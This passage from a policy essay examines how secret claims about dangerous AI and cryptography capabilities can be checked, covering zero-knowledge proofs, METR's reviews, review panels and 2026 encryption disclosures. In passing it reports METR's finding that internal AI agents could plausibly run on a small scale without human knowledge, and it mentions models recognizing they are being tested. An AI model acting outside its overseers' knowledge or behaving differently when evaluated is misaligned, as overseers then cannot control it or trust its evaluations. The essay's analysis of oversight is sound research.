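Gidney congratulated him the same day and explained how he had done it. Four months before the announcement, Google researchers had published the key idea, a way to multiply numbers using less memory, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney and his colleagues knew that anyone who read their earlier work could work out the method, and they did not expect it to stay secret through the year. Researchers who plan to withhold a method should first check whether they have already published most of it.

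Others soon improved on Google's result. More than 100 people and their AI agents entered an open contest to improve the point-addition step, scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the lowest score was less than half of Google's. The contest problem was slightly easier than Google's, so this comparison overstates the improvement. A version adapted to the real attack used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, for a score about a third below Google's better one. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

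#### Did secrecy backfire?

Gidney now thinks the experiment was a mistake and concludes, "We should just publish openly." He gives three reasons why proving a result while hiding the method tends to fail. First, announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that a little publicity can greatly increase the number working on it. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Third, criminals and hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

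Bischoff also says the secrecy backfired, though her statement that it lasted only a few days does not fit the dates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that in a field built on shared techniques, nobody can publish how many resources a circuit needs and expect to hide its design for long.

The secrecy failed, but it is harder to show that it made things worse. Gidney says people set up a point-addition challenge as a direct result of the paper. But a design that made stealing Bitcoin much easier would have attracted attention however Google announced it, and people could have started improving a published circuit on the first day. We don't know whether better circuits would have appeared sooner or later if Google had published its circuit.

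The secrecy also achieved little. The 63-day delay protected no one, because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack. It was also too short for a fix, since Google's own target for replacing its encryption is 2029.

The proof was better as evidence, since Schrottenloher's circuits showed that Google had been telling the truth and that people who believed the repaired proof in April were right to do so. Symbolic Software had many reservations about the proof but still advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum encryption. Its main complaint was that outsiders could only confirm a statement Google had chosen, and could not look for mistakes elsewhere or improve the circuits. It called for independent teams to reproduce the estimates, which later happened.

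Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared Google's decision to one that the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made in 1940, when they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. Google had to reveal more than they did because it wanted the public to act, so it published its own figure and hid only the design behind it.

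### What a computer cannot check

Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because a computer can test a circuit from start to finish. The same approach could work for some claims about software, such as a laboratory's claim that it has an input that makes a particular program crash. Babbush and colleagues knew of earlier attempts at this when Google published its proof, but only on flaws that were already public. The laboratory would still have to name the program, which might be enough for attackers to find the flaw.

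| Claim | Tool that could help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A model found a flaw that developers have not fixed | A commitment, opened after the fix | Whether the flaw is real, until then |
| A laboratory can break a cipher | A new public challenge | How the attack works and what it costs |
| A laboratory has a cheaper design for an attack | A zero-knowledge proof | Whether the testing program has mistakes, and whether anyone can build the machine |
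| A model helps beginners make a virus | A commitment to the trial's plan and data | Whether the trial happened as described |

None of these tools shows whether a model or a person made the discovery. In principle, a company could prove that a particular model wrote a particular answer by proving every step of the model's computation. That would take far more computation than Google's proof, and it still would not show whether the answer would help a beginner.

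A zero-knowledge proof also cannot establish uplift in a laboratory, but for a different reason. Suppose a company says that 20 of 100 beginners succeeded with its model and 5 of 100 without it. A proof could show that a hidden spreadsheet contains 200 rows and gives those totals. But someone at the company could have made up the whole spreadsheet, so the proof could not show that the 200 people existed, that the second group had no access to AI, or that the test tubes contained any virus.

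Commitments can still make such a trial more credible. If the company publishes a hash of its plan before the trial starts, it can't quietly change what counts as success. Publishing a hash of the raw data before anyone learns which group each person was in also keeps the company from quietly adjusting the results to suit its conclusion. But neither step prevents the company from recording false data, so someone outside the company has to watch the trial or inspect its records.

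## Letting outside reviewers see what the public cannot

An outside reviewer is a person or body independent of the claimant who sees restricted evidence and reports publicly on whether it supports the claim. The public then has to trust the reviewer as well as the claimant. The review helps only if the reviewer is competent, sees enough of the evidence and is free to report what it finds.

### The terms of a review

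A reader can judge a review much better after learning its terms:

- who chose the reviewer, and who paid
- what the reviewer could read, and what it could run for itself
- what it may publish, and whether the claimant can edit or block the report
- how the report records disagreement
- when somebody will reconsider what stays secret

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety reports, discloses many of these terms. In spring 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's argument was a claim of safety, but a reviewer could examine a warning in the same way.

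Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic shared the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", which might mean 1% or 49%. Five employees had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic questioned them again, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said so, and told Anthropic that the statement was inaccurate.

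METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR based its own conclusion on its tests and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. A reviewer who could answer only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" could not have reported both findings, so a review should judge the claim and the claimant's evidence separately.

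METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic review its text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could disclose any removal, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also veto the entire review. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

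METR published two versions of its review (METR, 2026). One assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix listed the differences, so readers could see which criticisms Anthropic had addressed by changing its text. In March, METR had done the same for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, which it had read without redactions (METR, 2026).

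METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have done so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

| Term | Review of Anthropic's report | Four-company pilot |
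|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Survey questions, an internal review and monitoring results | The companies' most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and details of how the companies used and monitored AI |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | Each company could redact or anonymize its own secrets, but none could veto the report |
| What readers would learn about that control | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything | Only those redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
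| Leaving early | METR could say that a review was under way | A company could withdraw silently |

The pilot gave METR more freedom to publish, but companies' right to withdraw silently is a serious weakness. Readers can't tell whether another company joined, disliked the early findings and left. METR also admits that its judgement was affected by its need for good relations with the companies. It contested few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering point that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These admissions make METR more believable, but they show how much a reviewer gives up when companies can refuse to work with it.

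### Who should review a claim

| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Can build large tests and consult security agencies | Companies don't control them, but their governments have interests of their own | Often early models with safeguards off, by agreement with the company |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Specialize in testing AI | Need companies' goodwill | Sometimes very deep, on terms the company accepts |
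| Expert panels, such as the NSABB | Can combine several fields | Members may depend on the field or agency they are judging | Can read all the evidence, but seldom run tests |
| Journal reviewers | Know the subject | An editor chooses them, though they may be the authors' rivals or friends | The manuscript and whatever else the authors supply |

Journal reviewers are the weakest choice for checking a secret result. They usually work unpaid and without secure facilities, and they report to an editor. If the journal publishes the paper, the public learns that the editor was satisfied, but usually not what doubts the reviewers had or whether they saw the withheld material.

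Government institutes have had some of the best access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But an institute that is good at testing hackers' tools may know little about running a laboratory trial with beginners. Anyone claiming biological uplift would do better to have virologists inspect the tasks and a statistician inspect the data.

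The speed of outside review also matters. METR's review of Anthropic's report took about seven weeks, and its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced during that time.

### What a confirmation is worth

In the earlier example, the estimated chance that a laboratory's model had a dangerous capability rose to 25% after the laboratory announced it. Suppose an outside reviewer confirms the claim. How much further the estimate should rise depends mostly on how often the reviewer confirms false claims.

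In a hypothetical set of 400 claims like this one, 100 are true. A careful reviewer confirms 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. A lenient reviewer also confirms 90% of the true claims, but 50% of the false ones.

| Reviewer | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Chance that a confirmed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 15 | 90 ÷ 105 = 86% |
| Lenient | 90 | 150 | 90 ÷ 240 = 38% |

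The careful reviewer's approval should convince most people, while the lenient reviewer's should barely change their minds, even though both recognize the same number of real dangers. A rejection from either is informative, because only 3% of the claims the careful reviewer rejects are true, and only 6% of those the lenient one rejects.

Nobody knows these rates for real reviewers, but a reviewer can provide evidence by publishing how many claims it has rejected, or by letting someone test it on old cases with known answers, including some false claims. A reviewer that has approved everything so far may be lenient, or may have seen only true claims.

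#### Why more reviewers may not help

If two careful reviewers err independently, on average they will both confirm 81 of the 100 true claims and fewer than one of the 300 false ones. A claim that both confirm is then 99% likely to be true.

But suppose the company gives both reviewers the same briefing. Of the 15 false claims that a careful reviewer wrongly confirms, say 12 get through because the briefing is misleading, perhaps because it omits failed attempts, and three because the reviewer makes a mistake. A second reviewer will probably catch those three but will be misled about the other 12. Both reviewers therefore confirm 81 true claims and about 12 false ones, so a claim they both confirm is 87% likely to be true, one percentage point higher than with a single reviewer.

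A second reviewer can add more if the company lets them choose different records to inspect, question the staff who did the work or run a new test. METR's judgement of Opus 4.6 depended on evidence that a second person reading only Anthropic's report could not have supplied.

A company can also mislead people by choosing which reviews to publish. Suppose it privately hires five careful reviewers whose errors are independent, and each has a 5% chance of confirming a false claim. The chance that at least one of them confirms it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If the public hears only that "an independent expert has confirmed this", the claim is about 60% likely to be true, not 86%. Companies should therefore announce each review before it starts.

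### The NeurIPS scheme

The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference would require papers to narrow their claims to match the evidence that other people can check. It mainly concerns safety claims, but it would also cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, whatever the paper concludes.

Authors would list each claim, say who can see the evidence for it, and describe which version of the model they tested and how. If a claim that a model helps beginners in a laboratory followed this rule, its wording might change like this:

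| Who can check the evidence | What the claimant could say |
|---|---|
| Anyone | "The model tripled beginners' success on these tasks" |
| A confidential panel | "The panel found adequate support for a threefold gain on these tasks, with the following reservations" |
| Nobody outside | "We have seen results that worry us, but no one outside has checked them" |

A panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms would review hazardous evidence. They could be academics without recent funding from a leading AI company, staff of government institutes, or researchers from evaluators that do not get most of their money from one developer. Members would have to stand aside if, for example, they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. The panel would read the material on a secure system that logs access and does not allow local copies, then publish a statement of 200 to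 500 words.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper claiming that a model's help with weapons stays below a threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The imaginary panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but adds three reservations. The AI system that graded the answers disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time, the authors had not tested the model as an agent that uses tools, and they had not checked whether it recognized that it was being tested. The public learns about these weaknesses without seeing the prompts. The invented authors also say that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation in incidents, but no outsider can check this, so it may appear only as background.

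Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or roughly one working day per member. That is enough time to find a missing comparison group or an unjustified threshold, but not to rerun a serious test. The pilot would take at most five papers a year.

A conference can discipline only people who want to publish there. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that laboratories value the legitimacy of peer review. That is true for their research papers, but a company with an urgent warning can put it on its own website, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December, and newspapers will report it the same day. Journalists and officials could still apply the wording rule to such warnings.

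A stronger objection is that the most alarming evidence may be the hardest to share, so the rule would weaken the most important warnings. But a company with unchecked evidence could still announce its concern and hold back its own model.

### The infohazard committee

Navaie proposes a committee to answer a different question, which is whether the claimant has good reason to keep the evidence secret. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study and at least one outside expert. Together they would complete and sign a form with five parts:

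1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it could do
3. whether redaction or restricted access would reduce the risk enough
4. how much to release, on a four-step scale from full publication to delayed release
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

If any part were missing, the committee would have grounds to refuse the restriction. A public log would record what kind of material the researchers had withheld, how restricted it was, when the decision was due for review and who had signed. Anyone could appeal against the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to review the decision on time. At least half of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new.

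The log would take little work to keep. When a company says that it has withheld "sensitive details", outsiders often can't tell whether anyone independent agreed or whether the company will ever reconsider. The log would record both, so a journalist could ask why a review date had passed without a review.

The committee would not be fully independent, because the lead researcher, who may benefit from secrecy, has a seat. For lower-stakes claims, all three members could work for the same company, since its own safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, and the safety reviewer need only be independent of the study. Navaie requires a named outside reviewer for stronger claims, such as a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk, and a formal standing body for claims that justify releasing a model. A public warning that might lead to new laws should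 meet that higher standard too.

Someone who can't see the material would also find it difficult to appeal. They could point out a conflict of interest or a missed date, but would be guessing about the threat itself. The log might list the signatures without showing that a member disagreed, so it should have a line for dissent.

The committee would also not decide whether the claim was true. It might reasonably approve secrecy for an attack that nobody had tested properly, and the claimant could then cite its approval as confirmation. A log entry should include a plain statement that the committee had judged only the restriction.

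### Levels of access

A reviewer's report is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the reviewer could do with the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes the access below it:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, and switch off safety filters | Broad facts about its training, its instructions, its safeguards and internal test results | At least 20 working days |
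| 2 | Retrain it on their own data and see how likely it thought each word was | Detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of its training data | More than 20 working days |

The first level may be enough to confirm that a model has a dangerous capability. If evaluators switch off the filters and watch the model take over a realistic test network, they don't need to examine its internal workings. The second and third levels are more useful for checking a claim that the model lacks the capability, because retraining a model can bring out skills that ordinary questions don't reveal.

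Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide the second level of access now with little security risk. They knew of no outside evaluators who had received the third level for a model whose internal workings the company keeps private. Evaluators often got less time than even the first level allows.

The access levels leave out the right to publish. An evaluator with the deepest access may tell the public nothing if the company can veto publication, while one with basic access and full freedom to report could settle an important question. A review should therefore state both the evaluator's level of access and its right to publish. In its four-company pilot, for example, METR would have learned far less if it had only had access to public models, and would have told the public far less if the companies had held a veto.

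### Capture, silence and leaks

Reviewers may become too close to the companies they review. Few people understand leading AI models, and many of them have worked for those companies, taken their money or hope to work for them. Strict rules on conflicts of interest reduce the problem but leave even fewer people to choose from. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let company researchers advise the panel without a vote when it lacks expertise, and would disclose their involvement publicly. They would also have the conference choose who hosts each review, so that authors couldn't choose the most lenient host. A common fund that all the companies pay into would also help, because no reviewer would lose a client by rejecting a claim.

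Nondisclosure agreements are hard to avoid if the evidence is dangerous, but they need not cover the reviewer's conclusions. Reviewers should insist on the right to publish four things without approval: that the review took place, whether they saw everything they asked for, whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether the company removed anything. An attacker would learn little from any of these. If an expert can't sign an agreement with those terms, the company should not be able to cite the expert's involvement as support.

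Companies and reviewers also disagree about whether reviewers should be named. The NeurIPS panel would sign its statement with members' roles rather than their names, which protects them from pressure. Navaie would name committee members so that they have a reputation to lose. Naming is better when a few people make a consequential decision, as long as each can also publish a dissent under their own name.

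Governments may keep quiet about a danger for reasons unrelated to public safety. An intelligence agency that reviews a new attack, for example, may want to use it. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack code. The stolen code became public in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Claimants can reduce the risk of such secrecy by involving agencies whose main job is defence and reviewers in more than one country.

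Any reviewer might leak, as Kaminsky discovered after he briefed his critics. If each of seven panel members has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 13%. Each additional person who reads the same briefing raises that risk and adds little evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries use, such as reading rooms, accounts that expire and access limited to what each person needs. An evaluator can also test a model on the company's servers without holding a copy. These measures don't stop people from remembering what they read, so a reviewer who needs only the test results should not receive the method.

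### What the law requires

Existing law mostly requires companies to show evidence to authorities, while the public gets summaries. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks explaining how they will handle serious risks.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code treats 20 working days as enough time for most tests, but it does not explain what "appropriate" means, which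 is partly why Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels of access.

California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the originals for five years. These requirements are close to what Navaie wants from a public log, but they don't include the committee.

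The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord, and on 3 December they set dates for some of its promises. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are each to hire their own outside safety auditors by 31 December. Standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and companies face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

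That arrangement would not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation or its co-signers on a September letter to the Senate, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They argue that companies control how much they disclose under voluntary transparency, and they want mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

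| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies, before the models' internal or public use | Set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

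Two earlier proposals would require less. A House bill introduced in June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The draft Great American AI Act included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Congress would have to choose between government and private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three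 bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

These rules concern what companies know about their own models. They would let a regulator check a company's warning, but would help little when an academic, a think tank or a rival company says that someone else's model is dangerous. Those claimants can still choose whether to show their evidence to anyone.

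## Releasing the evidence in stages: two cryptography cases of 2026

A good review helps the public decide whether to believe a claim, but the claimant must still decide who sees the rest of the evidence, and when. Staged disclosure means releasing evidence in steps, to wider audiences or in more detail, on a stated schedule or when a stated condition is met. Two discoveries about encryption became public within a week of each other in late 2026. Anthropic published one, its lattice results, in full after two weeks of private review. Anthropic and OpenAI have said very little about the other, a set of weaknesses they announced on 5 December.

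### Six steps

A claimant with dangerous evidence could release it like this:

1. Fix the claim. Write down exactly what the AI system did, how much of the work was its own and what is still unknown. Publish a commitment to the document so that nobody can quietly change the claim later.
2. Tell the people who can act. For a weakness in encryption, these include standards bodies, browser makers and the companies that carry much of the internet's traffic.
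3. Get an outside review. Give the reviewers enough time to understand the result, and let them publish their verdict.
4. Announce the danger together with something people can do about it.
5. Set a date or condition for the next release. Deadlines of 90 days suit software flaws, but if a fix takes years, a condition such as "when the main browsers have switched" may work better.
6. When the time comes, publish. If that would still be dangerous, explain the delay and set a new date.

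If a leak starts rumours while the reviewers are still reading, the claimant may have to announce early, so it helps to have a short public statement ready from the second step onwards.

### The rumours

On 16 November Anthropic sent its lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Neither the results nor the group was public yet.

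People were already speculating that AI laboratories had broken RSA, and the rumours grew over the next two weeks. On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more codebreaking "bombshells" (Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026)). He trusted his sources but had not seen the work. Two days later he added that the breakthrough he had specific information about would not imminently endanger any encryption now in use (America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026)).

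This did little to calm people. That weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to a web page where CIRG promised a statement. Weis said he had not meant it as an announcement or a hint, but many people took it as one, and speculation spread. Elon Musk said afterwards that he had heard the RSA rumour too. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi then posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but said it did not concern RSA.

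By 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA that uses 2,048-bit keys (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had told customers that it knew of no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

### The review group

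CIRG reviews advances in codebreaking and advises on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and prepare for the next one. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Ryan Williams of MIT.

Because Weis had announced the group, people suspected that Anthropic was behind it. He replied that it was independent. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group's website did not explain how it chose what to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. CIRG's assessment of the lattice results gives the date members received them, but not whether Anthropic could edit the text or whether anyone was paid.

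The members are competent, and several are leading experts on lattices. One, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the two standards that Anthropic's attack concerns. That qualifies him well to judge the attack, but also gives him a reason to hope it fails. The group would be easier to trust if it published its members' interests and the terms on which it receives secret material.

### What the lattice papers showed

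On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results found by an internal research version of Claude, and CIRG published its assessment the same day. One paper describes a way for a future quantum computer to attack certain structured lattices, which have a regular pattern that makes encryption faster. NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices of this kind. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

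The attack is important mainly because of how its cost grows. Let n be the size of each structured part of the lattice. For a lattice with a fixed number of parts, CIRG gives the attack's running time as

n^O(log n)

The O hides a constant, so this formula describes how the work grows with n but not how much work a given n requires. If the work were exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling n would multiply it by 2n², which is about 131,000 when n starts at 256. If the work were 2^n, the same doubling would multiply it by 2^256, a 78-digit number. Under the new attack, increasing n therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

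But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more parts, which also increases the number of operations the attack needs. CIRG estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards with this attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, and called the scale "galactic". Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

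CIRG therefore found no practical threat to current standards. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever make it useful. It advised organizations to:

- keep moving to post-quantum encryption
- choose the highest security level each application can support
- combine methods that rely on different mathematics
- design systems so that they can replace a method quickly

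It also asked AI laboratories to report which systems their models had failed to break, and how hard they had tried. Such reports would help defenders decide which systems to move to, and most would be of little use to attackers.

Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. The check confirmed that the proofs established the formal statements of the results. Somebody still has to compare those statements with the wording of the papers, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that only AI models had so far done this. The public also needed people who could explain what the theorem meant for real systems, because a bank can't learn from a proof alone whether it should be worried.

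Keegan Ryan, who had found the mistakes in Google's testing program, gave advice similar to CIRG's on 1 December. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), he told organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now. He thought they were more likely to expose data by rushing to change their encryption and making an error. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results meant.

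### The undisclosed weaknesses

The next day the US government gave a separate, more urgent warning. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work.

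On 2 December US agencies published three documents:

- The NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.
- An NSA technical advisory told them what to look for and replace.
- A joint statement from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

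The government said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but it did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, backed the call to move faster.

The timing caused confusion, because Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier. Otto reported the NSA's advisory as a result of those papers. But the papers described a theoretical attack on the new encryption standards, which the NSA was telling everyone to adopt quickly. A reader who thought there was only one discovery could reasonably wonder why the government was recommending those standards.

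On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with their most critical systems. The statement did not name any algorithm and apparently referred only to the published lattice work.

Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was clearer the same day. He said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and added that it was unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The discovery affected algorithms in current use, but he would not name them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about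 their bank accounts. The prime minister's office agreed that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026)).

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the finders in their joint statement on 5 December. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the statement confirmed a Financial Times report from two days earlier. The companies still did not name any algorithm.

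### Clues in the official advice

The NSA had to tell operators what to check first, and outsiders studied its list for clues. In its advisory, the agency asked operators to look for any algorithm outside its approved sets, such as any elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not flag RSA, and it accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as the basis for updated systems.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, pointed out that this list excludes the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web, and concluded that those curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also noticed that the NSA now allowed a common hybrid of a new and an older algorithm, after previously advising against hybrids. He took this as a sign that the agency was in a great hurry.

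Valsorda's reading is plausible, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA's approved sets already left out 256-bit curves before the new discoveries, so the advisory may partly repeat existing policy. The new attitude to hybrids is better evidence, but it suggests urgency without showing which algorithm is affected.

Other well-connected people gave different accounts. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the government had briefed his company and told engineers to assume that RSA was affected as well as elliptic curves (Constantin (2026), in *Prince*). Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a technical sense. They may call a system broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even when the attack is impractical to run. Rob Joyce, a former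 NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

As of 6 December, the NSA had not confirmed any of these readings. A claimant should still expect experts to compare new advice with old and draw conclusions from every difference. The NSA could have hidden the target better by telling operators to replace everything at once, but operators would not have known where to start.

Later defensive steps can reveal more. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain certificates that use P-256 (BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*). Google may have private information or may just be cautious, but attackers can also read the announcement.

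### The laboratories' reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test how well their models can attack encryption before releasing them, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so the companies consider this testing normal good practice. They also cite Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

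They say they told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, so some of the secrecy may have been the government's decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", because it has such a strong interest in encryption. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and build on it.

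The companies also have a good argument that they did not spell out. Whichever algorithm is weak, most organizations need to move to post-quantum encryption, and they can do that without seeing the attack. Publishing the method would mainly help the few groups able to use it, which are the groups the NSA worries about most.

The companies are also paying for some of the response to their own warning. Moving all their systems to new encryption by mid-2027 will be expensive, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. This is better evidence than a press release alone, though it doesn't prove that the findings are correct.

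### The critics

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects less to hiding the method than to the silence around it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he complains that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, said almost nothing and did not link its statement from its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes.

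As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the most important event in their field during their careers if they spoke. Everyone else has to rely on hints that may be wrong. He thinks the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government.

Soghoian also fears that panic will lead organizations to replace their encryption too quickly, which can shut down important systems. He compares the work to preparing computers for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

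His strongest complaint is about the experts, because a verdict from independent cryptographers would give attackers very little help. His concern about haste is harder to resolve, because naming the weak algorithm would let organizations replace it first and leave the rest for later, but it would also show attackers where to look. The argument for hiding the name is weaker now that so many people are guessing it, though official confirmation would still keep an attacker from pursuing a wrong guess.

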